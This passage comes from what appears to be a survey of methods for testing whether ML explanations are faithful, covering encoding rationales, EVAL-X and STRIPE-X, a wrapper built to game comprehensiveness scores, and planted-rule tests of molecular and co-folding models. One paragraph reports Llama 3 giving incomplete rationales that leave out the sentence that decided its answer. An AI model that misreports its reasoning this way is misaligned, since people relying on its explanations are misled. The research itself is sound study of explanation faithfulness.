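Liu, Wang and colleagues use overlap with human marks to measure whether the selected words cause the rating. According to Chang and colleagues, though, annotators labeled each sentence in about 1,000 reviews with the aspect or aspects it discussed, so the marks identify the topic rather than what determined the rating. The reviewers gave the ratings themselves, presumably based on the beer and not on their own sentences about it. Editing the text about smell afterward would not change the rating, so even the "correct" rationale is not a cause under the definition used for causes in the world.

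This also undermines the claim that taste adds nothing once the smell text is known. Suppose the rating always matches the actual smell, the smell text describes it correctly 90% of the time, and brand quality affects smell and the taste text as before. Given a favorable smell text, the rating is then positive 98% of the time if the taste text is also favorable, but only 66% of the time if it is not. A selector that included the taste text would predict better but score lower on overlap. Taste might also influence how people rate smell, but finding out would require an experiment with drinkers.

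The marked appearance reviews include 923 positive ones and only 13 negative ones, so the appearance score mostly measures whether a selector can find praise. The marks also cover 18.5% of the words on average, so a selector limited to 10% of the words can find little more than half of the marked words. Even if every choice is correct, its F1 can't exceed about 70. The best appearance score in the table, 65.7, is close to that limit.

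Researchers must also choose how to combine several annotators' marks. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale selected it. Under this rule, if three annotators each mark a different word, the combined rationale is empty, even if any one of those words would justify the label.

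Overlap is still useful for checking whether a smell rationale is about smell. But it measures plausibility, so it can penalize a faithful explanation. If a smell predictor relies on the taste text, a faithful rationale has to include that text, and every word of it would count as a mistake.

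## Explanations that encode the prediction, and the scores that reward them

When a rationale for a smell prediction consists of words about taste, it at least contains text that the predictor used. A selector can also choose words whose meaning the predictor ignores. Suppose a selector shows the first word of a review when it classifies the review as positive, and the last word when it classifies the review as negative. It passes on "I" from "I expected little and loved it" and "film" from "Superb acting cannot rescue this tedious film". A predictor trained alongside it learns that a first word means positive and a last word means negative. If the selector classifies every review correctly, the predictor does too, even though it sees only one word of each.

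This explanation is short and perfectly accurate by the usual standards, but the predictor would still return "positive" if the word in first position were "dreadful". This is an encoding explanation, which reveals the prediction through the choice of features rather than their content. The imagined film-review system that showed "disappointed" for a film about Iran did the same thing with a more believable word.

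### Why joint training permits a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that the standard training objective favors such codes. Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to maximize the average of:

log P(label | selected features) − λ × (number of selected features)

The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second penalizes every feature shown. Encoding the prediction in the choice of features does well on both. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature per input. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and only ten labels, so a selector can assign a different pixel to each digit. L2X, a popular selector, reached 96.0% accuracy on such pictures while showing its predictor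 a single pixel.

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In one example, a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. A heart scan is informative when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative when troponin is normal. The selector can show the heart scan to signal abnormal troponin and the X-ray to signal normal troponin, without showing troponin itself.

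### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect codes, Jethani and colleagues score each selection with a separate evaluator, a method they call EVAL-X. They hide each feature of each training example with probability ½ and train the evaluator to predict the label from the rest. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the visible features carry no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn from their values. Ideally, it learns the true probability of the label given those values alone. If it is given only "I" in first position, the best it can do is predict the share of positive reviews among those that begin with "I". If that share is about half, the toy selector's accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%.

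REAL-X, their remedy, trains its predictor in the same way, on random subsets, and then trains the selector to suit that predictor. They also built BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X, as a matched control. These are the results on handwritten digits:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
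| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's pixel is little better than a random guess. Separate training accounts for most of REAL-X's advantage, as the difference between the last two rows shows. On artificial data with a feature like troponin, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs.

Jethani and colleagues also trained the four methods to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Two radiologists each looked at the patches selected from 50 X-rays, in random order, and ranked the methods by whether the patches gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. REAL-X's patches tended to follow the margins of the heart, where a radiologist would measure.

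The radiologists' ranking is clear, but it measures plausibility, since they could not tell how a network used the patches. An explanation that encodes the prediction in its choice of patches can place them anywhere, so radiologists will often reject it, and L2X's accuracy did fall from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. The ranking may also partly reflect how much of the image each method showed, because only L2X had a fixed limit, of ten patches.

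### Encoded explanations that pass EVAL-X

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, set out to game EVAL-X on movie reviews. They first ran a classifier to get its predicted label. Then, for each word in the review, they divided its frequency in training reviews with that label by its frequency in the other training reviews, and displayed the words with the highest ratios. This procedure uses no information about how the classifier reached its prediction, yet a second model can recover the label from the displayed words every time.

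| Words shown | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The classifier itself was right 92.5% of the time. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of 10% as detection, so ten words are enough to avoid it. The margin is narrow, because the ten-word result had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across five evaluators, and some of them would probably have detected the encoding. With 20 words or more, the drop is much too small to count as detection.

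A second attack, which requires access to the evaluator, tests the review's words one at a time and displays any word for which the evaluator outputs the desired label, so one word is enough for a perfect match. To run the attack without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four evaluators of their own and took a majority vote. This version needed about 50 words to stay above the accuracy cutoff.

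The two attacks expose different problems. In the first, the displayed words are real evidence about the label, so EVAL-X correctly credits them, but they aren't evidence about the classifier. EVAL-X tests whether the selected words support the label, so it can't distinguish the words a model relied on from other words that support the same label. The second attack exploits the evaluator's mistakes, so a better evaluator would be less vulnerable to it.

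### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supplied the formal definition that earlier work lacked. Let S be a set of positions in the input and x_S the values found there. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur:

P(label | x_S, and the selector chose S) ≠ P(label | x_S)

In the toy case, a review with "I" in first position has a probability of about ½ of being positive, but that probability is 1 for a reader who knows that the selector chose to show that word. If the two probabilities are always equal, the reader learns nothing from the selection beyond the values shown.

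Their numerical example uses three fair coin flips, which can stand for troponin, the heart scan and the chest X-ray. If troponin is abnormal, the outcome matches the heart scan 90% of the time. Otherwise it matches the X-ray 90% of the time. Given a bad heart scan and nothing else, the probability of a bad outcome is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. But if the selector shows the heart scan only when troponin is abnormal, the probability is 0.9, and the extra 0.2 comes from the hidden troponin result.

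Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. This guarantee is weak because short explanations usually can't reach that score, and below it an encoding explanation can score higher than a non-encoding one. They propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for any information the selection gives about the label beyond what the displayed values give. The table applies both scores to the example, using the penalty weight of 20 from their experiments. The scores are average log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

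| What the selector shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant image | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the relevant image | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the heart scan | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always troponin | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the selector may show only one feature, the encoding selection gets the highest EVAL-X score. REAL-X trains its selector against the same kind of evaluator, so it should make that selection too. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it made the encoding selection on at least 80% of inputs in a simulation like this one, and on all the composite pictures of cats and dogs, where a color determined which animal counted. This doesn't contradict the perfect results that Jethani and colleagues reported, because their version could add the deciding feature for a small penalty.

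Explanations can also encode the prediction without joint training. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a 2024 language model, short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by a second sentence that either left the adjectives alone or swapped them. They asked the model for the sentiment about the movie and all the words that determined its answer. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the correct adjective but omitted the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective was correct.

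The definition states what encoding is and shows that EVAL-X alone cannot rule it out, but it can't establish whether a given real explanation encodes, because the probabilities have to be estimated. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that mistakenly associates one meaningless feature with positive labels and another with negative ones. A selector that displays whichever feature matches the label then gets a perfect EVAL-X score.

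Hsia and colleagues define encoding somewhat differently, calling an explanation encoded if its author used only the predicted label and had no other access to the model. Puli and colleagues ask whether the selection adds information about the label beyond what the displayed values provide. Suppose someone who knows only the predicted label selects a hundred strongly positive words. Those words may be enough to establish the label by themselves, so the explanation would be encoded under the first definition but barely under the second. Puli and colleagues note that their definition can apply to either the data or a model, depending on whether the labels come from the world or from the model's outputs. Even when the labels are the model's outputs, the definition concerns only whether the displayed values predict the output, which is a weaker property than having caused it.

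### Selectors that cannot pass on a code

Another approach is to build selectors that cannot encode the prediction. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) shows that a selector leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values shown in that selection. The toy selector violates this condition because whether it shows "I" depends on the rest of the review.

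Their method, SUWR, reveals features in rounds and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed. For the patients with chest pain, it could always start with troponin and then use the result to pick an image. But it has to make its first choice before seeing any features. That is reasonable for a medical record, where each field has a fixed meaning, but a review has no position that is always worth reading first.

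*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but makes it harder for the predictor to tell which features are hidden. Most selectors replace a hidden feature with a fixed value such as zero, which the predictor can learn to recognize as a signal. Hide&Seek instead substitutes a random value of the same feature from elsewhere in the data. Ideally, this value would also fit the visible features, but that is hard to arrange, so Hide&Seek draws each feature independently. A predictor could in principle learn to spot odd combinations, such as a high temperature alongside strong sales of hot chocolate. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, including those with highly correlated features.

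### Inputs with parts removed

Even without a selector, deletion tests are flawed because they give unnatural fragments to a model trained only on whole reviews. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, make the same objection to tests that delete a visual concept, such as a car tire, from an image. They add that it is unclear how to delete a concept cleanly, since replacing it with a gray patch or a zero may leave part of it in place or disturb other concepts.

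Hsia and colleagues showed how much this matters by wrapping a movie-review classifier in a second program. The program includes a detector trained to distinguish whole reviews, the highlighted words alone, and reviews without the highlighted words. It sends whole reviews to the original classifier. For highlighted words alone, it reports full confidence in the predicted label, and for reviews without them it reports zero. On whole reviews, both the predictions and the explanations stay the same, but comprehensiveness rises dramatically:

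| Explanation (top 10% of words) | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the wrapper scored higher than every real method without it. Sufficiency changed much less, because the original classifier was already confident when it received only the highlighted words.

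The wrapped model does lose confidence when the highlighted words are deleted, so one could call the scores accurate. But the detector causes that loss, which is unrelated to how the model classifies a whole review, and that is what a reader wants to know. The wrapper shows that two models can agree on every real review and still differ by 0.7 in comprehensiveness. Because it is a deliberate manipulation, it doesn't show that ordinary scores are inflated, though ordinary models may also handle fragments differently for reasons that nobody intended.

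The best-known fix is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers remove the highlighted features from the training and test data, train a new model on the rest, and measure how much accuracy drops. Because the new model was trained on fragments, the drop can't be due to their unfamiliarity. But the new model may use different features from the model being explained. If researchers delete "broken" from every complaint, a retrained filter can rely on "refund" instead, just as a smell predictor could use text about taste.

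Retraining also lets the new model learn a code from which inputs are missing, and whether this helps or hurts the explanation depends on the score. In the toy case, a model retrained on the remaining words can predict the label well from the position of the missing word, so ROAR correctly rates the explanation as poor. A test that retrains on the selected words alone would rate it as perfect. ROAR fails on the subtler code in the troponin example. Once the relevant image is removed, troponin and the other image carry no information about the outcome, so ROAR gives the encoding explanation its best possible score. In the experiment with cats and dogs, Puli and colleagues found that ROAR scored the equivalent explanation at 0.69, the same as the correct one.

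EVAL-X trains on random deletions from the start, so fragments are familiar to it and it can't learn to read the prediction from the pattern of gaps. Ellinson and colleagues object that one network can hardly learn to predict well from so many possible subsets. The fragments also vary little in size. With 784 pixels, the coin flips leave about 392 visible, with a standard deviation of 14, so the evaluator practically never trains on a single pixel. Its 11.4% score for L2X is believable because one pixel can't identify a digit, but its scores for other very short selections deserve more caution. Jethani and colleagues did compare EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features, and got similar results.

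### Scoring explanations by the predictors they induce

In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer proposed a score that doesn't involve deleting anything in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that anyone with an accurate account of what a model does with each feature should be able to reconstruct its outputs from that account alone. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, showing how the feature's value affects the output. For SHAP and LIME, they sort training cases by the feature's value, divide them into 20 groups and average the feature's attributions in each group. To predict a new case, they read the value for each feature off its curve and add up the results. The score is R², which is 1 if these sums match the model's outputs exactly and 0 if they do no better than always predicting the model's average output.

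The researchers tested four explanation methods on 13 real datasets with four types of model, and used nine artificial designs to check the theory. One method, accumulated local effects (ALE), adds up the small changes in the model's output as a feature moves through narrow ranges of its values. As a control, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but breaks their connection with the feature.

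| Explanation method | R², intact | R², shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

The score clearly responds to the content of the explanation, which not every measure does. When Selbæk and Hammer ran the same comparison with infidelity, the shuffled explanation scored better about two times in three. LIME scores low partly because its effects, though roughly right in direction, are too small. Fitting one multiplier per curve raises its R² to 0.762.

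The ranking depends on the data. With independent features, partial dependence is provably the best sum of one-feature curves, and SHAP did very slightly worse in the artificial tests. But when features are correlated, partial dependence runs the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, so it has the same problem with unrealistic inputs as a deletion test. Selbæk and Hammer also left out one real dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly with one model that the result dominated the averages, so 0.702 makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

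The main version of the score has no fitted parameters except a constant. Kumar and Ahuja give a good reason to fit so little. One earlier measure of concept explanations trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's internal values from the explanation, and such a network can reconstruct them well even from a poor explanation. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced more and more of an explanation with random concepts, only their own measure, which uses a weighted sum, gave consistently worse scores.

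Even an explanation computed by a fixed formula can reveal the prediction. Selbæk and Hammer warn against predicting a new case by averaging the total SHAP attributions of similar cases. A case's total depends only on the model's output, so it reveals the prediction however SHAP divides it among the features, much as the toy selector revealed the prediction through a position. Someone could invent all the individual attributions, keep the totals and get the same score.

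Their own construction avoids this by averaging each feature separately, but an explanation that only encodes the prediction can still score well when features are correlated. The lender's risk score, for example, used only late card payments, which had a correlation of 0.9 with late phone payments. Suppose an explanation method attributes each applicant's entire score to late phone payments, so that the attribution equals the prediction. Averaging the attributions of applicants with similar phone records gives a curve of 0.9 × x₂, which predicts the lender's scores with an R² of 0.81. If the two kinds of payment were unrelated, the curve would be flat and R² would be zero.

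The correct explanation would score 1, so the measure still ranks the two explanations in the right order. But an auditor who had only the phone-bill explanation would see a score slightly above SHAP's average on real data. Changing an applicant's phone record and running the model again would expose the mistake, because the risk score would not change.

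## Molecular binding models tested against planted rules

Counterfactual edits can help tell a bad explanation from a bad model, as researchers showed with models that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein.

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, and usually only some parts of the molecule are responsible. Chemists call the arrangement of those parts a pharmacophore. Once they know it, they can keep it and change the rest, for instance to make the drug less toxic. Neural networks can learn to predict binding from past experiments, so an attribution over a molecule's atoms might reveal the pharmacophore.

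However, past experiments are a poor sample of possible molecules, because chemists favor testing ones that resemble molecules already known to work. A fragment that has no effect on binding can therefore appear mostly in molecules that bind.

A model can even recognize chemists' habits. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, trained a classifier to guess which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule in ChEMBL, a public database of experimental results. The right author was among its top five guesses 60% of the time. They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule was active against a protein, giving it only the protein's identity and the first model's probabilities for each author. Its AUROC was 0.652, compared with 0.656 for a model given the molecule's structure in place of the author probabilities.

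Blevins and Quigley compare the authors' styles to the watermark on the horse pictures and conclude that a model can do well by inferring what a chemist was trying to make. But the author probabilities come from the molecule's structure, and simple models could recover individual structural features from them with a median AUROC of around 0.9, so the second model may have used ordinary chemistry indirectly. A matched control could replace the authors with 1,815 arbitrary groups of similar molecules.

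### Sixteen invented rules

For most real proteins, nobody knows exactly which atoms a correct attribution should highlight. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues therefore took real molecules from ZINC12, a large public database, and labeled them using 16 invented binding rules. Each rule used up to four fragments from a set of ten common ones, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Under one rule, a molecule binds if it contains a primary amine (a nitrogen with two hydrogens), an ether (an oxygen between two carbons) and a phenyl group (a ring of six carbons).

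They also tried to remove the bias by giving each dataset 1,200 molecules for every combination of the rule's fragments being present or absent. A rule with three fragments had eight combinations, and so 9,600 molecules. With this balance, none of the rule's fragments could serve as a surrogate for another. They set aside about 10% of the molecules for testing.

McCloskey and colleagues trained a graph convolution network and a message-passing network on each dataset. Both networks represent a molecule as a set of connected atoms, and represent each atom partly by the atoms around it. The researchers explained the outputs using Integrated Gradients, with a baseline molecule whose features were all set to zero. A network has no natural output for such a blank molecule, so they included it in training and labeled it as binding half the time, which gave it a neutral score of 0.5.

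### Attribution AUC

To compare the attributions with the planted rules, McCloskey and colleagues devised the attribution AUC. This is an AUROC calculated over a molecule's atoms: the chance that a random atom in the rule has a higher score than a random atom outside it. Here is an invented molecule with five atoms, two of which belong to the required fragment:

| Atom | Attribution score | In the rule? |
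|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | No |
| C | 0.15 | Yes |
| D | 0.12 | No |
| E | 0.08 | No |

Atom A outscores B, D and E, while C outscores D and E but not B. The scores therefore rank five of the six pairs correctly, giving an attribution AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

If a rule forbids a fragment, that fragment's atoms should count against binding, so McCloskey and colleagues reverse the signs of the scores before ranking them. When a molecule could satisfy a rule in several ways, they use whichever gives the highest value, which makes the measure somewhat lenient.

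These are five of the 16 results. The model AUC is the AUROC of the network's predictions on the test molecules.

| Planted rule | Graph convolution: model AUC | Graph convolution: attribution AUC | Message passing: model AUC | Message passing: attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
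| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The networks predicted the labels almost perfectly, but for the more complicated rules Integrated Gradients often highlighted the wrong atoms. Either its attributions misrepresented the networks, or the networks had learned something other than the rule.

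### Edits guided by attributions

McCloskey and colleagues distinguished the two by editing molecules where the attribution looked wrong. One molecule had the three fragments the rule required (a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group), and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding. The attribution credited these fragments but also several ring atoms outside the rule. The researchers altered those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The edited molecule still had all three fragments, but its score fell to 0.20.

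The network's prediction would not have changed if it had been using the planted rule. It was relying on a surrogate near the amine, which the attribution correctly identified. The attribution was therefore faithful, even though its attribution AUC was low.

In another molecule, for the last rule in the table, the attribution credited the carbon in a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen). Changing the double bond to a single bond lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule. McCloskey and colleagues found at least one successful edit for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

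These faults had not shown up on the test molecules because those came from the same database as the training molecules. Balancing the fragments in the rule does not remove their correlations with other fragments.

The edits prove that the networks had not learned the rules, but they are weaker evidence that the attributions were faithful in general. McCloskey and colleagues searched for edits that worked, and did not report how often similar edits to atoms with low scores would also have changed the answer. DeGrave and colleagues' random patches provided that comparison for the X-ray networks. The first edit changed both the ring atoms and the amine's distance from them, so it doesn't show which change mattered. Isolating one feature is often impossible, because removing a single atom can leave a chemically invalid molecule.

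### A hypothesis about a real protein

McCloskey and colleagues suggest using planted rules to check whether a dataset is good enough to test a hypothesis about a real protein. They tried this with ADRB2, a receptor that common asthma drugs act on. They hypothesized that binding requires a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a positively charged nitrogen group. They relabeled molecules from DUD-E, a standard benchmark, by this rule, which gave 934 positive and 14,290 negative examples.

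The network reached a model AUC of 1.0 but an attribution AUC of only 0.11, so atoms outside the rule usually received higher attribution scores than atoms inside it. Only the charged nitrogen group was highlighted consistently. After a small edit that broke the rule, the network's score fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

This test shows that even if the hypothesis about ADRB2 were true and the measurements had no errors, this network would not have learned it from these molecules. An attribution from a similar network trained on the real measurements would be a poor guide to the pharmacophore. The test can't show whether the hypothesis is true, because the labels were invented.

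### Networks with known rules

McCloskey and colleagues assumed that Integrated Gradients was faithful and took the successful edits as confirmation. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *WOMBAT*. They set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one known fragment. They checked each network on more than 5 million molecules without the fragment, and on molecules with it, and found no mistakes. So if an attribution for one of these networks highlights the wrong atoms, the explanation method is at fault.

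Matuszek and colleagues built each network with two versions of its final step. One takes the largest signal from any atom, and the other combines the signals from all atoms in a formula that works like a logical "or". Both versions classified the test molecules perfectly. With the "or" version, Integrated Gradients ranked every atom of the fragment above every other atom, in every molecule tested, for 11 of the 14 networks. With the largest-signal version, it did so for only one. They also built a network that detects its fragment reliably but makes Integrated Gradients spread credit across the whole molecule.

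A low attribution AUC can therefore come from a good model, and without the edits McCloskey and colleagues could not have told such a model from a flawed one. Their conclusion about the edited molecules is unaffected, because the fall in the network's score doesn't depend on the attribution method. It is unclear how often trained networks cause this problem. The hand-built networks multiply signals together in an unusual way, and Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that other designs would fail as often. They also left out fragments containing rings, so they could not test the phenyl rule.

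Attributions for real proteins can't be checked against a planted rule. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (2026) reports that four attribution methods often highlighted overlapping sets of atoms, and that these atoms tended to touch the protein. These results are encouraging, but all four methods use gradients, so they could share the same errors. Contact with the protein shows only that an attribution is plausible, because a network can rely on a surrogate that happens to touch the protein.

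### Common fragments and near misses

Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, studied which features of the data lead models to use surrogates. They used simpler models that receive a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries recording which small fragments a molecule contains. Each of their four planted rules required three fragments, and each dataset had 600 active and 600 inactive molecules. To explain an output, they looked for a subset of the entries that alone nearly reproduced the model's score.

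Many of the models had very high AUCs but poor attributions. Some explanations left out a required fragment. In a dataset where active molecules needed an alkyne, a benzene ring and a hydroxyl group, benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with activity.

A likely reason is that benzene rings are common, so many inactive molecules have them too. Alkynes are much rarer. If only 2% of the inactive molecules contained one, a model that ignores benzene and checks only for an alkyne would classify every active molecule and 98% of the inactive ones correctly.

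To fix this, Sundar and Colwell added matched decoys, which are inactive molecules with some but not all of the required fragments. For example, a molecule with an alkyne and a hydroxyl group but no benzene ring forces the model to take benzene into account. With these decoys, the explanations left out fewer required fragments.

Even with the decoys, explanations still credited fragments outside the rule. Ethers received credit because they often connect alkynes to benzene rings or to alcohols. This pattern existed in ZINC12 before anyone applied a rule. When Sundar and Colwell adjusted for such background correlations, the strongest remaining correlations were between the three fragments in the rule.

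McCloskey and colleagues' balanced datasets contained molecules with every combination of required fragments, much like matched decoys, but their networks still learned surrogates. This supports Sundar and Colwell's view that decoys are necessary but not sufficient. Adjusting for the background is harder with real experiments, because when chemists chose the molecules, it isn't obvious what background to compare them with.

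In real data, Sundar and Colwell found that attributions from accurate models often differed on which atoms mattered, and argued that at least one attribution must then be wrong. This is right if the attributions are claims about how binding works, but both could be faithful as accounts of two different models.

### Altered binding sites

Newer models predict where a molecule binds as well as whether it does. A co-folding model takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and a ligand (a small molecule that binds to the protein) and predicts the three-dimensional structure of the two together. AlphaFold3, from Google DeepMind, is the best known. A chemist would naturally explain the ligand's predicted position by its contacts with nearby amino acids.

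*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether those contacts affect the prediction. The main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids hold ATP's negatively charged phosphates in place. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains are close to ATP, in three ways, and gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also simulated the physics of each altered site to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

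| Binding site | Replacement amino acids | Time bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61% |
| Removed | Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% |
| Packed | Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% |
| Inverted | Amino acids with very different size and polarity | 0% |

On the original protein, AlphaFold3 placed ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its position in the experimental structure, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom placed it within 2.2. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter, and researchers usually count a prediction as correct if its error is below 2 ångströms. All four models kept ATP in the same position after the glycine replacements. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, some predictions shifted ATP, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside, and several predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Inverting the site made little difference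 to ATP's position.

Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold3 with the same three alterations on 285 protein–ligand pairs. With each alteration, more than half of the ligands that the model had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

For those ligands, an explanation that cites contacts with the altered amino acids would be a proxy rationale. The contacts may well hold the real ligand in place, but removing them did not change the model's output. The surrogate could be the protein's overall resemblance to others with known structures. Most co-folding models look up related proteins, and Masters and colleagues note that changing a few amino acids probably leaves the results of that search unchanged. The unchanged search results can't be the whole explanation, because they report the same behavior from Chai-1, which they say doesn't use evolutionary information from such searches.

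The glycine test is much weaker evidence than the tests with packed and inverted sites. According to the simulation, ATP would still be bound 42% of the time, compared with 61% for the original site, so a model that leaves it there may be correct.

The simulations also change how to interpret another test, in which Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose to stop it from binding to an enzyme. After the first methyl group, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket, while the other three models barely moved it. In the simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, so those three models were probably right, although the paper treats Chai-1's response as the expected one. With two methyl groups, the glucose stayed bound only 6% of the time, so from that point on the slow response of the other models, especially Boltz-1, looks like a fault.

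### The reviewers' objections

In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, reviewer Carlos Outeiral admired the method but considered the first version little more than two case studies. Masters and colleagues responded by adding the 285 pairs and MEK1, a protein–ligand complex absent from all the models' training data. Three of the four models placed MEK1's ligand well and still did so after each alteration.

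Another objection was that the paper had ignored the models' own confidence scores, which might warn users about bad predictions. In the larger test, among predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% matched the original position when the proteins were unaltered, and between 42% and 52% did when they were altered. A user who trusted only confident predictions would therefore still have accepted many doubtful ones.

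A third reviewer asked for experimental evidence that the altered proteins don't bind their ligands. Masters and colleagues had none, and they had run the detailed simulations on only a few systems. They also tried two quicker physics-based checks, which did no better than the models at detecting the alterations, so neural networks aren't the only methods that fail this kind of test. One check estimated that ATP would bind more strongly to the packed site than to the original.

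The most fundamental objection was that developers built these models to predict the structures of pairs that do bind. A model that assumes binding has to put the ligand somewhere, and its usual pocket is a reasonable guess. Masters and colleagues correctly point out that the models could have placed it anywhere on the protein's surface, but the models still had no way to predict that the ligand would not bind at all.

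### New ligands and an unusual site

Large tests on real ligands have been more favorable. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, used 551 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They judged 489 of these clear enough to score. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their true positions, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and DOCK3.7, a conventional physics-based program, placed 40%.

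AlphaFold3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to a ligand's similarity to those in its training data, so it was not just copying the position of the most similar known molecule. But up to 326 earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoffs, and all the new ones bind in the same active site, so a model could find the right pocket by recognizing the protein. That would not be enough to reproduce the ligand's exact position. AlphaFold3 put 92% of the ligands in roughly the right area, but positioned only about 70% of all the ligands accurately.

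Kim and colleagues also found signs that the models had not learned the full physics. Some ligands cause a loop of the protein to swing open by about 8 ångströms. AlphaFold3 predicted none of the 20 open structures, but it placed ligands accurately even when it got the protein's shape wrong.

Every Mac1 ligand in the test binds, so the result doesn't conflict with the one from the altered sites. Kim and colleagues separately tested whether the models could tell binders from non-binders, using molecules that earlier researchers had selected by docking and then tested in the laboratory. AlphaFold3's confidence in the ligand's position was less useful for telling them apart than docking scores or Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength. Boltz-2 may rely on a surrogate of its own. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (2026) found that it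 was better at picking out binders when they resembled molecules in its training data.

Researchers can test a model without altering the protein by using a drug that binds somewhere unusual. In *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, Obendorf, Doering and colleagues (2026) included zovegalisib, which binds to a hidden pocket of the enzyme PI3Kα, away from the site where ATP normally binds. AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 all put the drug in the ATP site, about 16 ångströms from its true position. They still put it there when the researchers blocked that site, and Boltz-2 did so even when directed to the correct pocket.

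This avoids two of the reviewers' objections, because the drug does bind and an experiment has shown where. The study included no other drug of its kind, but Obendorf and colleagues cite a separate benchmark that showed the same weakness on other proteins.

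## Planetary orbits and weather data: testing for the physical variable

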